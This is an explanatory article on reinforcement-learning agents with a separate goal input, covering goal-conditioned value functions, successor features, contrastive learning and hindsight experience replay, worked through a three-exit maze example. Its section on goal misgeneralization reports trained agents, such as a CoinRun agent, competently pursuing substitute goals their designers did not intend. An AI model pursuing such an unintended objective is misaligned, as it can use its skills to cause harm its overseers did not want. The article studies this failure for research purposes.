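# Agents built with a separate goal: goal-conditioned policies, successor features and planners with swappable rewards

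## What it means to build the goal as a separate part

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Engineers usually train one by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the program, until the score is high. The trained parameters then mix together how to get things done and what to get done. Some designs instead specify the goal in a separate part of the system, so a user can change it without altering what the agent has learned.

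Engineers like designs with a separate goal because one robot can then do many jobs. These designs also interest researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of these designs come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, and the agent picks an action, a. The transition dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, s′, after that action in that state. A reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability that it takes each action in each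 state.

Training aims at a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount, γ, lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when an agent might run for ever, and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner.

This set-up assumes the "reward hypothesis", which Murphy (2024) presents in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one numerical signal. Murphy adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Whether or not it is true, the hypothesis defines "a different goal" exactly, as a different reward function with the same dynamics.

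A value function predicts return. The version that matters most below is Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E averages over the possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in each of them. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With an accurate Q, an agent can act well by taking the action with the highest value, without looking ahead.

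Q-learning, a common method, starts with rough estimates of Q. After each step, it uses the observed reward and next state to move one estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation. It is model-free because it never estimates the dynamics. Other model-free methods adjust the policy directly. A model-based agent first learns a world model, which predicts what follows from an action in a state, and then uses it to choose actions, for instance by searching through possible action sequences. Murphy's reason for learning a model is that model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, and real-world interactions can be expensive.

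Either kind of agent may learn online, by acting and observing the results, or offline, from a fixed record of another policy's behaviour. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) points out that an agent learning offline cannot collect new experience to correct its mistakes. This can also limit which goals it learns to reach, because a record of agents heading for one place may contain little about how to reach another.

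### The three-exit maze

The three-exit maze, a toy environment small enough to solve by hand, illustrates these terms. The agent starts in a centre cell, from which corridors lead left, right and down. Each corridor has one empty cell and then an exit. The left exit gives 1 apple, the right exit gives 1 water, and the bottom exit gives 0.8 apple and 0.8 water. The agent receives its reward when it enters an exit, which also ends the episode. The discount is 0.9.

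What counts as reward depends on the goal. Under "apples only" it is the number of apples, under "water only" the amount of water, and under "both equally" the sum of the two. The Bellman equation is easiest to solve from the end. Under "apples only", an agent in the left corridor's empty cell gets 1 by stepping into the exit, so that step is worth 1. Moving left from the centre brings nothing at once and leads to that cell, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The same sum for every exit and goal gives the return for walking straight out:

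| Exit | Apples only | Water only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (1 apple) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right (1 water) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Down (0.8 of each) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 |

The best values from the centre are therefore 0.9, 0.9 and 1.44, and each goal has a different best exit. The corridors are the same in all three columns, so an agent that had learned the layout and the contents of the exits would only need to be told which of the three goals applied.

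### Why an ordinary agent has no such part

Suppose Q-learning has run in this maze with "apples only" as the reward, and the agent's value for moving left at the centre is 0.9. That number combines the size of the reward, the distance to it and the discount, but nothing in it shows that the reward was for apples. It would be the same if the designer had given a reward of 1 for reaching the left exit, whatever was there. A trained policy contains even less information, because at the centre it specifies only the move left.

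Murphy tabulates what the popular methods learn. Q-learning learns Q(s, a). REINFORCE, an early policy-based method, learns π(a|s), and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used successor, learns a policy and an estimate of how much better each action is than the average. None of these functions takes a goal as an argument. The reward function is also outside the agent. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in the traditional setting receives rewards for the transitions it experiences but has no access to the function that computes them. After training, the agent will keep walking left even if the designer stops computing rewards.

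Someone who knew the dynamics could recover the reward function from a perfect Q by rearranging the Bellman equation: R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]. The result describes the goal, but the agent still has no separate goal component to change. To make the agent seek water instead of apples, the designer would have to change the values at the centre and in the corridors as well. In a neural network, the same parameters contribute to the values of many states, so there are no separate entries to change. In practice, the designer retrains the agent with the new reward.

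### Four goal slots and the goal-swap test

A goal slot is the place in a design where the goal enters. Four kinds are in use.

- The slot may be an input to the network. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), takes the current state and a goal g and returns an action. In the maze, g could be the word "water" or the position of an exit.
- It may be a vector of weights on predicted features. The agent learns how much of each feature to expect, with discounting, if it takes an action and then follows a given policy; these predictions are its successor features. For walking out at the bottom of the maze they are 0.72 apple and 0.72 water. Weights of 1 and 0 turn them into the value under "apples only", 0.72, and weights of 1 and 1 into the value under "both equally", 1.44.
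- A return-conditioned policy has a number in the slot, the total reward it is to obtain. Only the amount can change, since the kind of reward stays as it was in training. Asked for 0.9 under "apples only", such a policy should go left; asked for 0.72, it should go down.
- In a planner, the slot holds a whole reward function. The learned part is a world model, and the planner searches it for the actions that score best under whatever function the user supplies.

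Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact goal representation paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. This distinction is useful for testing because the representation goes into the agent, while the experimenter can keep the measuring function and use it to judge the result.

A goal swap tests whether the goal is a separate part of the agent. The tester gives the agent a new goal without changing its learned parameters, lets it act, and measures the return under the new goal. The dynamics stay fixed, unlike in the wider problem of moving an agent to a new task, where the environment may change too.

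The return measured after a goal change is more informative when compared with the score of an agent that never received the new goal. If the goal of an agent in the maze changes from "apples only" to "water only", an agent that goes right collects 0.9, the best possible return, and the swap has worked completely. An agent that goes down collects 0.72, and one that ignores the change and goes left collects nothing. A change from "apples only" to "both equally" is less revealing, because an agent that ignored it would still collect 0.9 out of a possible 1.44, or 62.5%. A fairly high score is therefore weak evidence that a swap worked when the old and new goals overlap.

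### Wrong goals and lost skills

Alignment researchers came to the separation of goals and skills differently, by studying how trained agents fail in situations unlike those in training. An agent may lose its competence, or it may competently pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The second failure is called goal misgeneralization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past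 the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it was as consistent with "move right" as with "get the coin".

Agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Even the original agent missed it a little less often than a policy that could not detect the coin would have, so saying that it "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong.

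Langosco and colleagues also examined where in the agent the wrong goal lay. Their agent had an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of states and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single component holds the agent's goal.

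Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent has the wrong goal or has lost a skill, since one can always describe incompetent behaviour as competent pursuit of a different goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an observed path. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function, with an average taken over many candidates. The second is that it is following a fixed rule from observations to actions, with no objective. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new setting on a path that is more probable under the first explanation. They tested this in a grid world with artificial paths. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route got 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

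An easier check is to score the agent on both the intended goal and the suspected substitute. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this with substitute goals that are not used in training. If the score falls on the intended goal but stays high on the substitute, incompetence is a poor explanation.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tightens the definition by requiring that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the ability. The definition does not require the agent to represent any goal internally. It therefore describes behaviour and leaves open what is inside such a network, or inside the maze-solving network that the CoinRun team trained to seek cheese.

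The problem arises because training can leave the goal ambiguous. In the three-exit maze, "collect apples" and "leave by the left exit" call for the same moves, so more practice there can't distinguish them. They call for different moves only when someone swaps the contents of the left and right exits. (This is the reverse of a goal swap, since the surroundings change and the intended goal stays the same.) *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge badly in some other situation. Then a training procedure that may return any capable agent that behaves optimally in training may return one that pursues the wrong objective. The proof shows only that this can happen; how often it does depends on which objectives a given network and training method tend to learn.

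Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, most of them on two such objects in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced in training. One score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. A short list of scores therefore largely describes which objects these agents head for, even though they have no goal slot.

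The distinction matters for safety. Langosco and colleagues expect only accidents from an agent that has lost its skill, whereas an agent that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong objective can use that skill to bring about arbitrarily bad states. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, had already proposed treating the robustness of an agent's capabilities and the robustness of its objective as separate dimensions. Langosco and colleagues suggest that in reinforcement learning, capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of the environment's dynamics, and goals to the reward function. Agents with a goal slot are designed to keep these two separate.

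A separate goal input does not remove the ambiguity about what the agent has learned to pursue. Suppose engineers had given the CoinRun agent such an input and had set it to "coin" only on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end. That training would not have determined whether "coin" referred to the coin or to the right-hand end.

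## Networks that take the goal as an input

The most direct way to give an agent a separate goal is to make the goal an input to the function it learns. The idea predates deep learning. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) proposed a method for agents whose goal changes while they work. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the example of a robot that delivers to different places. Ordinary Q-learning suits this robot poorly because, after each delivery, the values it has learned still refer to the previous destination.

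### One value function per goal

Kaelbling's method, DG-learning (for "distance to goal"), keeps a table of DG(s, a, g). This is the expected number of steps to reach g if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The entries satisfy a relative of the Bellman equation:

DG(s, a, g) = 1 + E[min DG(s′, a′, g)]

The minimum is taken over the next actions a′, and DG is 0 once the agent is at g. In the three-exit maze, an agent at the centre needs 2 steps to reach the left exit if it first moves left, and 4 if it first moves right and has to come back.

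The main gain comes from what Kaelbling calls all-goals updating. Where an action leads does not depend on the agent's goal, so the agent can learn about every goal from each step. An agent that steps from the centre into the left corridor can update its estimated distance to all three exits, whichever exit it was heading for. Kaelbling reports that, with this addition, DG-learning coped with changing goals using an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning.

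The table takes a lot of memory because it needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. With 10,000 states, four actions and any state as a possible goal, it has 400 million entries. The original version of all-goals updating also required a complete list of goals in advance, according to *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which extended the method to a single neural network.

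*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) widened what could count as a goal. Its system consists of many small learners, called demons, each with its own value function. Four things define a demon's task: a policy, a reward for each step, a final reward, and a termination function that gives the chance of stopping in each state. A discount of 0.9 means a 10% chance of stopping after every step. None of the four has to match the rewards or endings of a robot's actual job.

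In one experiment a wheeled robot spun at random for 100,000 time steps while eight demons learned from the same stream of data, each with a different sensor's reading as its reward. The researchers paused the learning from time to time to test each demon's policy on the robot, and by the end all eight were close to optimal. A single demon learning from its own behaviour needed about 25,000 steps, so the robot learned eight goals in the time it would have taken to learn four one after another.

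A user of Horde switches goals by giving control to a different demon, so the user can choose only goals that already have a demon. A ninth sensor would need a new demon, which would not benefit from anything the other eight had learned about their own goals.

### One network for all goals

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the collection of value functions with one network, which they called a universal value function approximator (UVFA). One version, V(s, g), estimates the best return available from state s when the goal is g. The other, Q(s, a, g), estimates the best return if the agent takes action a first. To choose actions using V, the agent must also know where each action leads, which Q doesn't require.

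Each goal has its own reward function and its own discount. When the goal is to reach a particular state g, they are:

R_g(s, a, s′) = 1 if s′ = g, and 0 otherwise

γ_g(s′) = 0 if s′ = g, and the usual discount otherwise

The zero discount makes the task end at the goal. Without it, an agent could step off the goal and back on to collect the reward again. The Bellman equation becomes:

Q(s, a, g) = E[R_g(s, a, s′) + γ_g(s′) max Q(s′, a′, g)]

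The same g appears on both sides, so the equation holds for each goal separately. Only the network's shared parameters connect the values for different goals.

If the goals in the three-exit maze are the exits themselves, the correct values of V are these:

| Agent's position | Goal: left exit | Goal: right exit | Goal: bottom exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left corridor | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
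| Right corridor | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Bottom corridor | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

Schaul and colleagues compared two ways to build a network that produces such values. The first concatenates state and goal into one long input and passes it through an ordinary network, which can combine the two from the first layer onwards. The second has two streams. One turns the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and the other turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). A simple function then combines them, usually the dot product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

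V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

For the maze, φ(s) could be a row of the table and ψ(g) a list with a 1 in the goal's position and 0 elsewhere. Goals are often states themselves, so the two streams can share their first layers. What the network learns about a place as a current state then also helps it represent that place as a goal.

### Training by factorization or by bootstrapping

The two-stream design allows training in two stages. The researchers first put the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They factorize the table, which means finding a short list of numbers for every row and column so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list reproduces the entry where they meet. This stage uses only the values, not the descriptions of the states and goals. They then train φ to produce each state's list from its description, and ψ to do the same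 for each goal. ψ can then produce a list for a goal that had no column in the table.

Factorizing first made training about ten times faster than fitting the whole network at once. This comparison used Lava World, a small grid with deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. In another world, a maze of four connected rooms, lists of three numbers captured much of the table. One number appeared to distinguish the inside of a room from its corners, and the other two appeared to encode which room it was.

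In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Schaul and colleagues took the values in the table from a Horde, with one demon for each training goal.

The alternative, direct bootstrapping, is Q-learning with the goal added, and it needs no demons. The algorithm picks a recorded transition and a goal at random, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for that goal using the network's own estimate of the next state's value, and moves Q(s, a, g) towards the result. Training is unstable because the network learns from its own estimates while generalizing over both states and goals. Smaller learning rates help but slow training down. The researchers also replaced the dot product with γ raised to the distance between φ and ψ, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. The resulting policies fell short of the optimum but generalized well, as long as training covered about a quarter of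 the possible state-goal pairs.

### Tests on goals left out of training

Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room Lava World. On the other half, its policies reached a useful level of quality, measured on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is optimal. Those test goals were scattered among the training goals, so the network only had to interpolate.

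Extrapolation was much harder. In the four-room maze, the network trained on goals in three rooms and was tested on goals in the fourth. The training data did include states from the fourth room, and the two streams shared features, so the network could apply what it had learned about those states to the new goals. Its policy quality on these goals was 24% (±8 percentage points). That is better than random, but an agent that had fully learned the maze would have needed only the new goal's location to reach it.

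Two further tests measured predicted values. A network built from 12 demons in a three-room Lava World had a mean squared error of 0.6 on its training goals and 0.4 on 25 unseen ones. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each goal was to eat one pellet, and the network received that pellet's position on the screen. Trained on the values of 29 demons, it produced value maps for five other pellets that resembled those of demons trained directly on those pellets. Both tests give weaker evidence, since a network can predict values well and still rank two actions wrongly. The researchers describe the resulting Ms. Pac-Man policies only as "decent", based on preliminary experiments.

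Further training closed the gap quickly. On new goals in Lava World, a network that had already learned other goals performed well after about 1,000 samples, while one that started from scratch needed 100,000. This does not count as a successful goal swap, because the network still needed retraining.

Arora (2024), in *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, repeated the test with the fourth room held out, using agents that first choose a reusable skill and then choose actions within it. A version with separate vectors for states, goals, skills and actions reached unseen goals in about the optimal number of steps, while an ordinary UVFA took longer. The ordinary UVFA also did worse on goals it had trained on, so the goals being unseen doesn't explain the whole difference. The test covered only three goals, with ten episodes for each.

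### Learning the same function by contrast

A later method learns a goal-conditioned Q-function without rewards or bootstrapping. It borrows from contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from a record of an agent's behaviour and repeat three steps:

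1. Take a state and action from the record. Pair them with a state that the agent reached later in the same run, choosing nearer states more often, in line with the discount. This is a matching pair.
2. Pair the same state and action with a state from a random point in the record. This is a mismatched pair.
3. Adjust two networks, φ(s, a) and ψ(g), so that their dot product f(s, a, g) is high for matching pairs and low for mismatched ones.

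If training succeeds completely, f has a known value:

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

Here p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of being at g later, after taking action a in state s, and p(g) is how common g is among all the sampled future states. Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward for a goal as the probability of reaching it at the next step, times 1 − γ, so p(g | s, a) is exactly Q(s, a, g). Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest f also has the highest Q. A separate policy network learns to choose actions that make f high.

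In the maze, suppose the record holds equal numbers of walks to each exit, the agent never turns back, and only the final states count. A third of all walks end at the right exit, but every walk that moves right from the centre ends there, so the ratio is 3 and f is log 3, or about 1.1. No walk that moves left ends there, so training pushes f as low as the network allows. The network learns which way to walk for each exit without receiving a reward.

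The record mixes runs towards different goals, so the network estimates how likely the agent is to end up at g on average over the goals it was given, rather than how likely it would be if it were trying to reach g. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of training still improves the policy, up to a small error, in an idealized setting where the algorithm discards runs that would have been much more or less likely under the goal actually reached. Discarding runs sometimes hurt performance in practice, so the main experiments left that step out, and the proof does not strictly cover them. Even so, on the hardest simulated robot-arm task, moving an object from one bin to another, their method was the only one they compared that succeeded from direct readings of the state.

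Contrastive training also works better with deeper networks, which had helped other reinforcement-learning methods little. Networks in this field usually have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,024 layers in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025). Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times higher than four-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, over 20 times higher in long mazes and over 50 times higher on tasks with a simulated humanoid. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal. A gain of more than fiftyfold therefore means that the humanoid with a four-layer network spent fewer than 20 steps near its goal, so the largest ratios partly reflect how badly the small networks did.

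Performance often improved sharply at a particular network depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. In a maze with a wall between the start and the goal, it struggled on the ground with 64 layers but learned to vault the wall with 256.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the values that the networks assigned to positions in a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal to get around a wall. The four-layer network's values seemed to follow straight-line distance to the goal, while a 64-layer network's values followed the route around the wall. The four-layer network had learned a measure of closeness to the goal that works in open space but fails behind a wall, even though its goal input was correct.

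Deeper networks also did better on unseen combinations of start and goal. In a U-shaped maze, the researchers trained only on pairs at most 3 units apart and tested on pairs up to 6 units apart. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest.

These gains depended on the agent collecting its own data. Deep and shallow networks both did poorly when they learned from the experience of a shallow agent, which explores less. On fixed datasets, the researchers found little evidence that depth helped, and four layers often did best. A larger network can learn more from varied experience, but it does not make up for gaps in what the agent has explored.

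### What a goal input guarantees

A goal input lets the agent's actions depend on the goal, and lets a user change the goal without changing the parameters. Training determines whether the actions depend on the goal in the right way. If two goals require different actions, an agent that ignores the input will score badly on at least one of them, so training pushes it to use the input. There is no such pressure when the goals require the same actions.

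The input also limits which goals a user can express. Colas and colleagues describe goals given as exact states, target positions, images and sentences such as "find a red object or a wooden one". An agent in the maze that takes positions as goals cannot be given the goal "both equally". The user has to work out that the bottom exit is the best place for that goal and ask for that position, and so solves part of the problem for the agent.

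The goal is only partly separate from the rest of the network, because the network processes a new goal with the same learned weights as everything else. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, observe that this kind of generalization to new goals relies on the network's ability to interpolate between the task descriptions it has seen. An agent can therefore do badly when given an unfamiliar goal, even in surroundings it knows well.

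Suppose an agent in the three-exit maze receives its goal as a pair of coordinates, with the centre at (0, 0). It trains on the apple exit at (−2, 0) and the water exit at (2, 0). A user then asks for the third exit, at (0, −2). The second coordinate was 0 throughout training, so the agent has had no chance to learn what it means. The simplest assumption is that the network ignores it and interpolates along the first coordinate. The values at the centre are then:

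| First move | Apple exit (trained) | Water exit (trained) | Third exit (interpolated) | Third exit (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Right | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Down | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

The agent goes left or right and takes an efficient path to the wrong exit. It may have gone down the third corridor many times while exploring, but moving down was never the best action for either training goal. A real network would behave less predictably. In the concatenated design, the second coordinate was always 0 during training, so the first-layer weights on it would still have their random starting values. A request for the third exit would make those weights affect the output for the first time. The two-stream design has the same problem, because ψ has not learned to represent this goal either.

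The practical remedy is to train on many more goals than users are likely to request. All-goals updating and hindsight relabeling both do this without collecting extra experience. Hindsight relabeling treats the state an agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal.

### When something other than the input selects the goal

An agent can also respond correctly to its goal input and still have preferences that the input does not control. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which the input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice among them was often inexplicable. The paper explores implicit goal conditioning as an explanation, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues and so act as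 a second, unplanned goal input.

The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had a similar problem, but it had no goal input. Work by Dorn and colleagues suggests that a goal input determines only the parts of the goal that it can express. If a maze agent's input can specify "fruit" or "water" but not which of two fruits to take, the agent may learn to base that choice on anything that happened to vary with it in training, such as the colour of a wall.

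Swapping the goal input would not be enough to reveal whether something besides that input selects the agent's goal. A tester would also need to keep the input fixed and vary the surroundings. If the agent then changes its destination while the requested goal remains just as easy to reach, something else is selecting the goal.

### Targets that the agent cannot reach

Some planning agents generate their own goals. They break a long task into a series of target states and try to reach them one after another. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the model generating these targets sometimes produces states the agent cannot reach, and that most agents pursue them anyway. Zhao calls this behaviour delusional planning, and distinguishes targets that are permanently infeasible from those that are only temporarily so. In the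 maze, an exit at the top would be permanently infeasible, while an exit behind a door that is shut for the moment would be temporarily infeasible.

A goal-conditioned value function can fail to reveal that a goal is unreachable. The correct value is 0, but the network has to estimate it for an input unlike those in its training. In the example above, the interpolating agent would give a non-existent exit at (0, 2) the same values as the real one at (0, −2), and would set off left or right with an estimated return of 0.81. Contrastive training has a similar gap because both its matching and mismatched pairs use states that the agent has visited, so the network never learns to recognize an impossible goal.

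Zhao's remedy is a separate learned evaluator that estimates whether a target is feasible, so that the agent can reject infeasible targets. Adding the evaluator significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent. The evaluator too needs suitable training data, including examples of targets that the agent cannot reach.

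## Relabeling failures as successes at other goals

Training on many goals helps only if the agent sometimes reaches them. Goal-reaching tasks often give a reward only on success, and an untrained agent may never succeed. Every action then appears equally bad, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a bit-flipping task. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must match a random goal row within n steps. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, and an episode passes through at most 41 of them, so a random episode reaches the goal at most about once in 27 billion attempts. Rewarding the agent for visiting new states does not help, because there are too many states to visit.

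The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which also gives the agent credit for getting closer to the goal. In the team's robot-arm experiments, the simple shaped rewards they tried failed on every task. The team suggests that such rewards penalize clumsy early movements. Some of their agents learned not to touch the object at all.

### Hindsight experience replay

Their own solution keeps the success-only reward and changes the goal after the event. Each round has five steps:

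1. Act. Draw a goal and let the agent pursue it, with some randomness in its actions.
2. Store. Save every transition in a memory called the replay buffer, together with the goal and the reward.
3. Pick substitute goals, usually from the states that the agent reached in the same episode.
4. Recompute the reward. For each substitute, work out what every transition would have earned had that been the goal, and store the transition again with the new goal and reward.
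5. Train on random batches from the buffer, treating original and substitute goals alike.

The last step needs an off-policy method, such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Unlike Kaelbling's all-goals updating, hindsight relabeling uses only a few goals per step, but it chooses goals that the agent is known to have reached.

Suppose the goals in the three-exit maze are again the exits, with a reward of 1 for success. The designer asks for the water, at the right exit, but the agent walks left and reaches the apple. The buffer then holds four transitions:

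| Entry | State | Action | Next state | Goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Centre | Left | Left corridor | Water | 0 |
| Original | Left corridor | Left | Left exit | Water | 0 |
| Relabeled | Centre | Left | Left corridor | Apple | 0 |
| Relabeled | Left corridor | Left | Left exit | Apple | 1 |

If all value estimates start at 0, the original entries leave them at 0. The last relabelled entry raises the value of moving left in the corridor, for the goal "apple", towards 1. The entry above it then raises the value of moving left at the centre towards 0.9. The agent has learned to fetch the apple from a failed attempt to fetch the water. It will not know where the water is until a run ends at the right exit.

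### Which goals to substitute

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies:

- "Final" uses the state in which the episode ended.
- "Future" uses k random states that came after the transition in the same episode.
- "Episode" uses k random states from anywhere in the same episode.
- "Random" uses k random states from the whole of training so far.

"Future" worked best, with k at 4 or 8. Above 8, performance fell because the buffer held too little data with the original goals.

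Later work chooses the substitute goals more carefully. Luu and Yoo (2021), in *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment*, favour goals for which the agent's value estimates are most wrong. Their method needed 2.9 times fewer samples than the original on simulated robot-arm tasks. Another weakness of the original method is that the states an agent has reached may all be far from the goals that matter. To address this, Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, look for reached states that are both easy for the current policy and close to the real goals, then send the agent to those.

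### The original experiments

On the bit-flipping task, Q-learning with a neural network coped with up to 13 bits. With relabeling it easily handled 50.

The robot experiments used a simulated arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target on a table, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Without relabeling, the agent could not solve any of them. With a bonus for visiting new states, it made some progress, but only on the sliding task. With relabeling, it solved all three almost perfectly, although for the lifting task the researchers started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. Relabeling helped even when the target was the same in every episode, and the agent learned faster when the targets varied.

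Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the lifting policy on a physical robot. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after they retrained it with small random errors in its observations.

### What relabeling presupposes

The designer must be able to compute the reward for every goal and name a goal that a given state satisfies. This is easy for the arm, where the goal is a position for the object and the simulator reports its current position. It is harder for goals such as "fold the laundry", which many different states satisfy. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard method assumes yes-or-no rewards and exactly one achieved goal per state. The bottom exit of the maze, which holds both apple and water, violates the second assumption if the goals are "apples only" and "water only".

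Using the whole state as the substitute goal can also make the goal too specific. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) gives the example of robot tasks where success depends only on the objects' positions, but the full state also includes the gripper's position and various velocities. It relabels with a set of acceptable states instead.

Like all-goals updating, relabeling relies on the dynamics being the same for every goal. If an attendant read the agent's goal and locked the left corridor whenever the goal was the apple, the relabeled entries in the table would be false, since an agent sent for the apple could not have walked down that corridor.

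Even when these assumptions hold, the episode must contain something worth relabeling. If the arm never touches the box, the box ends where it began, so the substitute goal required no action. Romio (2026), in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, found that an agent that learns reusable skills for handling objects succeeded less than 11% of the time with plain relabeling, and up to 90% of the time with a second set of substitute goals.

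### Recent versions

Matthews and colleagues avoid choosing substitute goals by returning to all-goals updating. Their network takes only the state as input and returns values for all goals at once, so the user selects a goal by choosing which output to read. They tested it on a version of the video game Craftax with 512 goals, from collecting one piece of wood to crafting a diamond pickaxe. Relabeling each transition with all 512 goals would have been 264 times slower. The network beat hindsight replay on average but often did worse on easy goals, probably because it has to spread its computation over all the goals. Training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it removed this weakness.

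Other researchers have extended relabeling to goals stated in words, where it isn't obvious what a failed attempt achieved. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed runs by language-model agents. It accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in the goal and two separate language models judge that the run achieved it.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this relabeling to a robot controlled by a network that takes camera images and a written instruction. A second model takes a video of a failed attempt and writes an instruction that describes what the robot did, or reports that the robot did nothing of interest. The same model then scores a whole group of attempts against the new instruction.

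They tested the method on a physical robot with the instruction "put the green container in the bowl", which the robot had never carried out successfully. It often grasped a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. After 160 attempts it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 22% for the same training without relabeling. The new instructions had to match the behaviour. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, shuffling them among groups of attempts cut success from 94% to 0%.

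### Why luck looks like skill

Relabeling treats every outcome as one the agent could have achieved on purpose. In random environments, it therefore overestimates the value of actions that succeed by luck. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that relabeling is unbiased in deterministic environments, where each action has a fixed result, if the agent can reach every goal from every starting state.

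Bayes' rule shows why. Let g be a substitute goal from later in the episode. Among the transitions relabeled with g, the next state s′ follows action a in state s with this probability:

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

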